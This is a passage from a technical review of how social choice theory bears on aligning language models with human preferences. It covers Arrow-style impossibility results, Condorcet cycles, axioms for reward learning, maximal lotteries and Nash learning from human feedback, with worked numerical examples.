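Habib and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which a policy is misaligned with every group. Suppose there are N groups and N actions, and each group accepts only one action, which no other group accepts. They argue that an algorithm maximizing social welfare would choose each action with probability 1/N. With ten groups, each would find the model's behavior unacceptable 90% of the time.

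If each group gains one unit of welfare from its own action and none from the others, every mixture of the N actions yields an expected total of one unit, so maximizing welfare does not lead to the even split. Always choosing the first group's action does just as well and leaves that group fully satisfied. The reason to favor the even split is fairness between the groups. Habib and colleagues cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for it, but that theorem concerns insincere voting and does not imply an even split.

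Their graded version is more informative. Each group now rates actions between 0 and 1, giving its favorite 1 and every other action a low value ε. A group counts as aligned if the policy's average rating reaches its threshold τ. Under the even split, each group's average is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ε = ε + (1 − ε)/N

This is below even the lowest threshold, τ_min, when

N > (1 − ε) / (τ_min − ε)

provided that τ_min is greater than ε. For example, if ε is 0.1 and every threshold is 0.5, the right side is 2.25. Two groups would each get an average of 0.55 and be content, but three would each get 0.40, and the policy would fail all of them.

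No other mixture of the three favorites satisfies all three groups, since each group needs its favorite at least 44% of the time. The developer could satisfy two groups by alternating between their favorites, but the third would get only 0.1. The developer therefore has to choose between failing all three equally and satisfying only some of them, and more data would not remove that choice. The argument's weak point is its assumption that each group dislikes every action except its favorite, which rules out compromise. If all three groups rated some fourth answer at 0.6, a model that always gave it would satisfy them all. Habib and colleagues go too far when they add that a single group with such a sharp preference makes universal alignment impossible, since the other groups might be happy with that group's favorite.

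### Cycles among many responses

Arrow's theorem shows that trouble can arise, and a developer might hope that it rarely does. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, argue that it is nearly certain when there are many responses. They first prove that, barring ties, a reward model can match every majority verdict, scoring y above y′ whenever most annotators prefer y, exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. They then show that the probability of a cycle among n responses satisfies

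P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂·n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches one as the number of responses grows, while the number of annotators stays fixed at three or more. Earlier work on elections mostly studied a few candidates and a great many voters. Language models reverse the proportions, since a model can write any number of responses for a handful of annotators.

The simplest version assumes that each annotator ranks the responses independently and at random, with all orders equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. Adding annotators raises this to at most about 8.8%. Adding responses has a much larger effect. With three annotators, 300 responses can be split into 100 separate triples, each with a 5.6% chance of a cycle. The chance that none of these triples produces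 a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%, and this ignores triples that overlap.

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. An annotator fills in a ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to each one's weight. They also show that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n. The cycles therefore tend to reach the top of the ranking, where they affect which response should win.

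Much depends on the assumptions. The weights must stay between two fixed limits however many responses there are. If no weight may exceed another by more than a factor of four, an annotator prefers the less popular of two responses at least one time in five. Such a limit excludes gibberish, which practically everyone ranks below a sensible answer. The annotators' rankings are also assumed to be independent draws from one distribution, whereas real opinions have structure that can prevent cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities do not cycle if the alternatives lie along a single scale, say from blunt to gentle, and everyone likes an alternative less the further it is from their favorite point in either direction. Ties are still possible with an even number of voters. Disagreement about tone might fit this pattern, but disagreement that mixes tone, politics and accuracy probably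 does not.

A cycle can also be harmless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. The cycle does not affect a model that always gives the fourth response. The definition also treats reversing a 51-to-49 verdict as a failure, just like reversing a 99-to-1 verdict, and Liu and colleagues leave open how far a reward model falls short when it cannot match every majority. They acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that developers stop training well before the limit used in the analysis. Their simulations confirm the mathematics but do not measure how often annotators' preferences cycle.

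### Samples of opinion and limited models

The aggregation rules in Arrow's theorem take everyone's complete ranking as input and may return any ranking. A developer sees only a sample of judgments, and a model cannot produce every combination of behaviors across prompts. Qiu (2024) asked in *Representative Social Choice* whether Arrow's impossibility result still holds given these differences. Qiu's framework has many issues (for a language model, these would be prompts), each with N possible outcomes. The rule takes as input the rankings of randomly sampled people on randomly sampled issues. It then picks from a candidate set, which contains every combination of rankings that the model can express.

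Qiu adapts unanimity and independence so that they must hold with a probability approaching one as the sample grows. Qiu also adds a condition called convergence, which requires the rule to settle on one order of two outcomes unless the population is split exactly in half. If there are at least three outcomes and the model can express every combination of rankings, no rule meets all three conditions. The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's. Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a single opinion. A large sample reveals those opinions, convergence makes the result practically certain, and the blocs then act as Arrow's voters. None of them can be a dictator, because the rule cannot distinguish blocs of the same size.

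A second theorem covers models with built-in limits. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged if, whenever the model can express a combination with v above u, it can also express the same combination with those two swapped. Each privileged order can be drawn as an arrow from u to v. If the arrows for any issue form a loop through three or more outcomes, no rule can meet the three conditions. A model that can rank three responses to one prompt in any order without affecting its other behavior has such a loop, so the limits help only if they are quite severe. Without loops, a rule can meet them for at least some candidate sets, but Qiu leaves open whether one exists for every set.

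Qiu also shows that a rule based on samples can be reliable. When each issue has two outcomes, a developer can choose the candidate that agrees with the most sampled judgments. If the sample is large enough, that candidate will agree with the population nearly as well as the best candidate would. Scoring rules, which rate each candidate against the sampled rankings, have a similar guarantee for more than two outcomes. However, a rule based on samples still faces Arrow's dilemma.

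### Ways around the theorems

The theorems of Arrow and Qiu apply to rules that use only rankings, return a definite result for every profile, and satisfy independence. A developer can drop any of these features.

Most voting rules drop independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of the research since Arrow: if a rule uses only rankings, weakening independence is the way to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individuals with vetoes. That leaves many usable rules, including the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs. Losing independence is probably a bigger problem for language models than for elections. Candidates in an election decide for themselves to run, but a model generates the responses that annotators compare, and in the earlier 55/45 example the presence of response C decided whether A or B won. Some rules limit this kind of effect better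 than others, so the choice of rule still matters.

Another way out is to drop Arrow's restriction to rankings, which *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) calls "a restricted informational basis". For example, the three voters in Condorcet's cycle could rate each option from 0 to 10, and the rule could add up the ratings.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
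| Person 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 12 |

Adding the ratings removes the cycle and puts B first. Changing the ratings of C can't affect the order of A and B. But the sum is meaningful only if a point is worth the same to everyone. If each person stretches the scale so that their favorite gets 10 and their least favorite 0, the ratings of A and B depend on C again. Whether to use comparable ratings depends partly on the rule's purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, rankings are easier to justify as the input to a vote than to a judgment of what is best for society, which Sen thought might require comparable measures of welfare. Ordinary RLHF comparisons don't provide these measures, but Halpern and colleagues review richer kinds of questions that can recover some of the missing information.

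A third way out is for the developer to draw one annotator at random for each answer and follow that person's ranking. The result is always consistent and respects unanimity, the chance that A ranks above B depends only on how people rank those two, and everyone has equal power. Qiu's convergence condition excludes this rule, because a population split 60 to 40 would get the minority's order 40% of the time. The rule is also too crude for a chatbot. If one annotator in a thousand likes racist abuse, one answer in a thousand will contain it. Maximal lotteries also choose responses partly at random, but they give weight to majorities.

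None of this helps when no answer is acceptable to every group. Drawing a group at random then produces the same even split that Habib and colleagues describe, and ratings can help a developer decide whom to disappoint, but someone will still be disappointed. Their result holds up against these replies, but only in contexts where no compromise exists.

### Neutral rules and acceptable rules

The theorems support well the claim that no rule is value-neutral, which is different from the claim that no rule is acceptable. Every rule gives up something that people have reason to want, and deciding what to give up is a value judgment. *The Specification Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so no way of weighting them is correct. On that view, the difficulty would remain even if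 all annotators agreed, because it arises within a single person's values.

The claim that no rule is acceptable needs a further premise, that a rule is unacceptable if it breaks even one of the conditions for even one possible profile. Arrow's theorem doesn't provide that premise, and accepting it would mean rejecting every election and every committee that ranks three or more options. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) treats the theorem as a sign that humanity has no coherent common objective, but grants that human welfare can still rise over time through technology and through institutions that work despite disagreement. Habib and colleagues use a different standard, under which every group can veto every answer, but hardly any public institution could meet it.

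Mishra's proposals make more sense if some rules are acceptable. Publishing the voting rule in a model card is useful because rules differ and outsiders may have good reason to prefer one. If Arrow's theorem showed that every rule was unacceptable, serving narrower groups would not help, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more people who can disagree about three or more responses. Only a model for a single user avoids the problem, by making that user the dictator, and few people would object to that.

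## The view that better rules for learning the score can repair aggregation

Arrow's theorem leaves many usable rules, so choosing among them can be treated partly as an engineering problem. Researchers who take this approach state a condition, or axiom, that the learned score should satisfy. They check whether standard training satisfies it and, if not, look for a method that does. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on two axioms. One is Arrow's unanimity condition, applied to scores. The other, pairwise majority consistency, applies when the majority verdicts on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and it requires the reward model to produce that ranking if it can.

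When every response gets its own score, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses as the Borda count does, so it never reverses a unanimous preference but can overrule a majority, as in the 55/45 example. When the scores share parameters, training can fail to respect even a unanimous preference.

### Linear scores

In the model that Ge and colleagues study, each response y has a list of numerical features φ(y), and its score is a weighted sum of them:

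r(y) = θ · φ(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + …

Training can change only the weights θ. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of features, using their own weights. Ge and colleagues call aggregation under these limits linear social choice. It corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a convenient special case, since many developers also train the features.

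The main theorem covers almost any convex loss, meaning one whose slope never decreases as the error grows. For each such loss, including the Bradley-Terry loss, there are annotators and responses for which the linear score that minimizes the loss violates both axioms.

The proof uses three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), plus a slightly shifted copy of each. A larger group ranks the three originals in that order, and a smaller group ranks them in reverse. The best fit spaces their scores evenly, which requires a positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second. The copy of the third response has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, so the fitted score ranks it below the original. Yet both groups prefer the copy, the smaller because it dislikes the first feature and the larger because it cares far more about the second.

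*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) simplifies the construction to four responses. For a numerical example of this version, suppose the only features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators always choose the more detailed response, the rest always choose the warmer one, and everyone compares every pair.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
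|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.48 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 10.1 | −0.01 |

D is slightly more detailed and slightly warmer than C, so everyone prefers it, but the Bradley-Terry fit scores it lower. The fitted weights for detail (−0.011) and warmth (−0.098) are both negative, although no annotator dislikes either quality.

The weights are odd because they have to separate A, B and C, which two thirds of annotators rank in that order. B should score well above C. Rewarding detail would raise B a little but raise A ten times as much. Penalizing warmth works better because B has five points less warmth than C. That penalty alone would put A slightly too far above C, so a small penalty on detail corrects this. C and D are so similar that their comparison barely affects the total loss.

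Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. A wide gap between two scores is penalized heavily when annotators disagree about the pair, so disagreement restricts how far the scores can spread. The available spread goes to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features, and a comparison on which annotators are unanimous may have neither property.

Pairwise majority consistency also fails in the same example. The majority verdicts form the ranking A, B, D, C, which a score equal to detail alone would produce.

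### A rule that satisfies both axioms

Training on the majority's verdict for each pair, instead of on everyone's labels, restores pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that with linear scores, no rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. Sometimes no linear score matches every majority verdict, so the rule has to reverse at least one. It may reverse a unanimous preference, because the verdict is the same whether everyone agrees or only 51% do.

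Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It uses the Copeland rule's count of majority wins but considers only rankings that some linear score can produce and that reverse no unanimous preference. Among the responses that can come first in such a ranking, it gives first place to the one with the most majority wins. It then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled. In the example, A wins three contests, B two, D one and C none, so the rule returns A, B, D, C.

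The rule satisfies both axioms and two others. A response that more than half of annotators rank first comes first, and the winner stays first if an annotator moves it up. The rule is manageable to compute because the number of small optimization problems grows only with the square of the number of responses. It also doesn't require complete rankings, only the majority preference on each pair of responses and the pairs on which annotators are unanimous, which a developer could estimate from samples.

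Under this rule, however, two groups of annotators that each produce the same ranking may produce a different one when a developer pools them. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with annotators, avoids that problem. But its linear version can violate unanimity, and forcing it to respect unanimity brings the pooling problem back. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF.

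Their guarantee also requires each annotator's ranking to come from a linear score. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask what happens when it doesn't. Suppose three responses have a single feature, length, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can rank them only from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest. If everyone prefers the response of middle length, no linear score can rank it first, and the rule of Ge and colleagues returns nothing.

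Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test for such cases. For each comparison that the score must respect, the test takes the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. A suitable linear score exists unless these differences sum to zero under some set of nonnegative weights that are not all zero. In the length example, the differences are +1 and −1, which cancel. A linear score can produce any ranking when the responses outnumber the features by at most one and their feature vectors are in general position. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the original proof by Ge and colleagues gives a wrong value for one set of weights, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

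### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

A more flexible score, such as a quadratic, could give each of the four responses in the table any value, so it would put D above C. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, a larger set of responses brings back both failures. They prove that the unanimity failure also returns for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of the parameters. In both proofs, they add enough responses to force the score into the same bad shape near the unanimous pair. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have the same weakness.

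These theorems show that each model size fails on some dataset, but not necessarily on the data a developer has. Making the model larger while keeping the data fixed may well remove a particular reversal.

Hollender and Kraiczy's positive result depends on conditions on the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions, linear training satisfies unanimity for a broad class of convex losses, provided that at least two annotators have different weights. The guarantee extends to responses that nobody compared. Equal length matters because long arrows in some directions can dominate the fit even when the directions are evenly covered.

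A developer can easily equalize the lengths by rescaling the differences before training. In the detail-and-warmth example, this is enough. The weights become about 1.7 for detail and 0.25 for warmth, and the score ranks the responses A, B, D, C. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. In the example, every difference except the one between C and D involves a trade-off between detail and warmth.

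Majorities can still lose under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of annotators use one set of weights and 49% use another, pairwise majority consistency requires the score to follow the first group completely, then switch completely to the second if 2% of annotators change sides. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise. Hollender and Kraiczy also suggest that unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than many people, who will seldom all agree. A response that is worse than another on every principle should not get a higher score.

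The features also determine which disagreements a reward model can detect. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's error into two parts. The first arises when the features make different responses look the same. The second arises when the model can tell responses apart but no set of scores fits the comparisons, as in a cycle. They argue that richer features reduce the first part and tend to increase the second, so an intermediate number of features is often best. In experiments with synthetic data and with human judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number.

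The split is useful for diagnosis, but it is a weak argument against richer features. The example given for it is a cycle of three responses with two-to-one majorities. One feature leaves two of the responses indistinguishable, and adding a second makes all three distinct. The best fit predicts an even chance for every pair in both cases, so the total error is the same and only its classification changes. More generally, a model that adds features to a smaller one can copy the smaller model's scores, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher. If error is lowest at an intermediate number of features, the cause must be imperfect fitting, limited data or extra restrictions on the scores.

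### Losses for other voting rules

The rule of Ge and colleagues works by solving a series of optimization problems, which fits poorly with the way developers train neural networks. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep ordinary training and change the loss. Their soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

σ(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / τ)

where y⁺ is the chosen response and τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the annotator and close to 1 if they don't, so the sum approximately counts disagreements. The Bradley-Terry loss, in contrast, keeps growing as a wrong gap widens. As τ approaches zero, the best scores give the Kemeny ranking, or the closest that the reward model can express.

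In the 55/45 example, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with 45% of annotators about A and B, with 45% about A and C, and with nobody about B and C, for a total of 0.90. The ranking B, A, C has a total of 1.00, and B, C, A has 1.10. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the lowest total, so it puts A first, while Bradley-Terry training puts B first.

An and colleagues also propose a soft Copeland loss, which levels off for large score gaps in a similar way and adds a small penalty on them. They prove that for any single pair, the gap that minimizes the loss favors the majority's choice, but this doesn't establish that the whole ranking follows Copeland's rule. If the curve becomes a sharp step and the penalty vanishes, the loss adds up the margins of victory, which is the Kemeny criterion, whereas Copeland's rule ignores margins.

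The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover these losses, because they are not convex. They may still violate unanimity, since the linear version of the Kemeny rule can. The experiments by An and colleagues do not test this, since they use synthetic preferences over five to nine alternatives and give each alternative its own free score. Training may also be harder, because the soft Kemeny loss is almost flat where the scores are wrong by a wide margin, which leaves little gradient to correct them.

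### One label per comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well if it violates these axioms. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so the share of annotators in the data who prefer a to b is either 0 or 1. In the equation behind the Borda theorem, these shares then add up to the number of comparisons that a response won. If each response's score can be set independently, training therefore gives the highest score to a response that won all its comparisons, and it recovers the full ranking if the labels form one.

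The "majority" in this theorem is the one person who labeled the pair, so training follows the labels, which may not reflect the population's preferences. Suppose a developer draws a different annotator at random for each pair in the 55/45 example. Everyone prefers B to C, and A has a 55% chance of winning each of its two comparisons.

| Labels for A | Chance | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C | 30% | A |
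| A beats B, loses to C | 25% | three-way tie |
| A loses to B, beats C | 25% | B |
| A loses to B and C | 20% | B |

A would win a majority vote against either rival, but it gets the sole top score only 30% of the time, compared with 45% for B. If one annotator instead ranks all the responses to a prompt, the scores fitted to that prompt follow one randomly drawn person's ranking, and A comes first 55% of the time. OpenAI used this format for InstructGPT, with four to nine responses per ranking. Over many similar prompts, the model's shared parameters probably average the labels and move the scores back toward the Borda count.

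Xiao and colleagues call this agreement with the axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair keep only the majority's choice. The same equation then counts majority wins, so training on these labels follows Copeland's rule and puts A first in the 55/45 example. When scores can be set freely and annotators provide complete rankings, this method satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and the requirement that a Condorcet winner come first.

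The method needs many labels when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, a random sample of three will have the same majority only 57% of the time, a sample of nine 62%, and a sample of 101 about 84%. The method also treats a bare majority like a unanimous one, which is why it no longer guarantees that a unanimous preference will be followed once the scores have to be linear.

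### Reversals in real data

The unanimity failures of Ge and colleagues and of Hollender and Kraiczy are mathematical constructions. The closest thing to an observed failure comes from Nasipuri and colleagues, who used rankings collected for the Habermas Machine. In that system, a language model drafts statements for groups discussing a public question. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues repeatedly sampled 500 votes, described each statement by 768 features from a frozen text model, and fitted linear scores.

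They compared Bradley-Terry training with two methods of their own. Both add a correction to each statement's score so that the corrected scores satisfy the axioms, and keep these corrections small. The second also penalizes the linear part of the score for reversing preferences. New statements have no corrections, so the table shows how often the linear part alone reversed a preference.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
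|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Corrections plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Some of the majority reversals may come from the Borda count, which can overrule majorities even when the scores can be set freely. It never overrules a unanimous group, so the reversals of unanimous preferences (2.24%) must come from the limited features or from incomplete fitting. The failure therefore also occurs outside artificial examples. But the rates cover only the comparisons used for fitting, and a linear score on frozen features is much simpler than a fully trained reward model. None of these papers tests whether a deployed chatbot's reward model reverses preferences that all its annotators share. Such a test would need several annotators for each pair, and the usual datasets have only one label per pair.

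A reversed score also may not change a chatbot's behavior much. In the proofs, the two responses in the unanimous pair are nearly identical, so their scores are close too. In the detail-and-warmth example, C leads D by 0.011. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, that gap increases C's frequency relative to D by only about 12% from the starting model. A reversal between responses that differ substantially would matter more, and the Habermas Machine results do not include the size of the gaps.

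## The view that a model should follow a lottery over responses

Most of the rules discussed so far produce a ranking or a set of scores, which training then turns into a probability distribution over responses. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose aggregating annotators' preferences directly into such a distribution. They recommend the maximal lottery, a rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984.

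### The majority margin and the maximal lottery

The rule uses only the majority margin between each pair of responses:

M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y)

where P is the share of annotators with that preference. If 55% prefer A to B, then M(A, B) is 0.10 and M(B, A) is −0.10. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one response from each and take the average margin. A lottery p is maximal if this average is never negative, whatever the rival:

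Σ p(y) · q(y′) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0 for every lottery q

A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second pays the first the margin by which people prefer the first player's response. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a positive average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some lottery guarantees an average of at least zero, and that lottery is maximal. To check whether a given lottery is maximal, it is enough to test it against each single response.

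In Condorcet's three-person cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. If the lottery gives the three responses probabilities a, b and c, its average margins are:

- against A: (c − b)/3
- against B: (a − c)/3
- against C: (b − a)/3

None of these may be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. This is possible only if all three are equal, so the maximal lottery gives each response one third.

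When the margins around a three-way cycle differ, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the 23 voters whose ballots elected three different winners under three rules, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The lottery is therefore 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. B gets the highest probability because the only response that beats it, A, loses to C by the largest margin.

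In the 55/45 example, A is a Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 0.10. A lottery that gives B and C probabilities b and c loses to A by an average margin of 0.10 · (b + c), so the only maximal lottery always selects A. Removing C doesn't change this lottery, but it does change the winner under Bradley-Terry training. More generally, removing a response that the lottery never selects has no effect on it. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect it either, although Halpern and colleagues note that near copies can.

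Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, which shows that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions. The theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result because the group chooses among lotteries and its preferences can contain cycles.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write too many different responses for anyone to list the margins between them all. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to approach the same kind of solution through training. The method, NLHF for short, begins with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. A developer can start with a language model that is asked which response is better, then train it on human comparisons.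 The preference model doesn't assign each response a score, so it can represent a cycle. In the ideal case, unlike a Borda score, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on which other pairs annotators compared.

A preference model's estimates for a pair of responses in its two possible orders should add up to one. According to *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025), several preference models in current use do not guarantee this symmetry, which the method's theoretical properties require.

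The next step is a game between two policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that a response from π is preferred to one from π′. The developer looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

π* is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching when both use it. It is also the maximal lottery. For any pair of responses, P equals 1/2 + M/2, so P(π ≻ π′) is one half plus half the average margin between the policies. Maximizing the worst-case chance of winning is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case margin. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, so its average margin is never negative. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this still holds when some annotators are indifferent, as long as those annotators choose at random. An interface that nudges them toward the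 first response shown would break this condition, so the order of the responses should be random.

As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the starting model π₀. The first player's payoff then becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

so each player pays for its own drift. This game has exactly one equilibrium, but it is no longer exactly the maximal lottery.

To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues introduce an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step it blends the current policy with the starting model and uses the blend, m, as the opponent. It then updates the policy to

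π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(α · P(y ≻ m))

where α is the step size. Responses that tend to beat the blend become more likely. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of steps. With many older methods for solving games, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing dozens of large language models to average them would be impractical. With Nash-MD the latest policy converges by itself. The proof treats every response's probability as freely adjustable, so real language models need an approximation. The model writes one response, the opponent writes another, and the preference model's verdict serves as the reward.

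The opponent can be the current model (pure self-play), the fixed starting model, or a blend of the two. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) treats this choice as a trade-off. Self-play makes the result depend less on the policy that generated the data, but staying close to that policy may have some benefit.

Munos and colleagues compared these opponents on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred the best model trained against a blended opponent to an RLHF model 60% of the time. The model trained by pure self-play won 49% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and the one trained against the fixed starting model won only 15%. They caution that these results don't establish that NLHF is better than RLHF, since the two used different learned models of preference and the researchers did not tune the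 settings thoroughly. Results from a single AI judge are also weak evidence of how either method handles people who disagree.

### An experiment with three colors

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference in aggregation more directly. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on a single prompt that asked for a favorite color from red, green and blue. For each dataset, they simulated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colors and a member of an invented population. They trained one copy with ordinary RLHF and another with Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method related to NLHF.

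| Population | RLHF answer | Self-play answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same people, without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people in a cycle | Green, always | Each color about a third of the time |

The first population repeats the earlier example of five voters, in which the majority's favorite (here blue) loses the Borda count. Dropping green reverses the RLHF model's choice between red and blue but leaves the self-play model's unchanged. In the cycle, the three colors are equally good choices, and the RLHF model chose green only because of randomness in training.

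These results all agree with the theory, but the experiment is about as easy a test as possible, because the model can try all three one-word answers many times. It shows that self-play can find a maximal lottery over a few options. It is still an open question whether self-play can do so over millions of possible essays.

### Average welfare in the worst case

The case for maximal lotteries so far depends on how much one values majority comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give a different argument, based on how much people benefit from the responses. They assume that each user gets a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 from response y. The welfare W(π) of a policy is the average utility of its responses over all users. The distortion of a method f is then

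dist(f) = the largest possible value of (max W(π) over all policies π) / W(f)

over all populations of users, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 3 means that in the worst case the method achieves a third of the best possible welfare.

Users reveal their utilities only through noisy choices. Each user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))), so every person has a separate Bradley-Terry model. The parameter η measures how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. If η is 1, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 only 73% of the time. If η is 10, the user almost always picks the better of those two responses, and still does so 73% of the time when the difference is only 0.1.

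Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5 and about 20% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and all the other responses at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time because it hardly cares. The two effects cancel, so every comparison comes out at 50%. Response a has an average utility of 0.20 against 0.08 for the rest, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. With many responses and one comparison per user, no method can do better than guess. In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

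D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this bound. The proof rests on the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest at zero and flattens out. This gives an upper limit on the chance that one response beats another, in terms of average utilities:

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ η · (W(y)/4 − s · W(y′)), where s = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η

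The maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the welfare-maximizing policy, so the left side of the inequality averages at least zero when y is drawn from the lottery and y′ from that policy. The best possible welfare is therefore at most D(η) = 1/(4s) times the lottery's. For the Borda winner, which RLHF selects when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the proof must use the inequality twice, so the bound is D(η) squared.

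| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for the maximal lottery | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF grows at least linearly with η, and at most quadratically. The lower bound is about twice the maximal lottery's rate, and RLHF may not reach the upper bound.

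A penalty for leaving the starting model makes the difference between NLHF and RLHF much larger. NLHF keeps the same bound when its welfare is compared with that of the best policy equally close to the starting model, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in η. In the example that proves this, annotators mostly compare responses a and b with a third response, c, and seldom with each other, so the fitted reward ranks a and b in the wrong order. This matters because the starting model almost never writes c and the penalty keeps it that way, which leaves RLHF to choose the worse of a and b. The example requires annotators to see responses very different from those the starting model writes. Developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses, and the exponential result is not known to hold in that case.

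The bounds also don't show that the lottery is better for a typical population. Suppose that in the 55/45 example the larger group values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.1 and A at 0. B's average utility is 0.945 and A's is 0.55. If η is 10, the larger group often picks B by mistake, so B wins 60% of its comparisons with A and the maximal lottery chooses B. If η is 100, the mistakes disappear and the lottery chooses A, losing about 40% of the achievable welfare. The Borda count picks B in both cases. More careful annotators make the lottery's result worse here because the larger group's mistakes were the only sign that its preference for A over B was weak.

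### Answers that vary by chance

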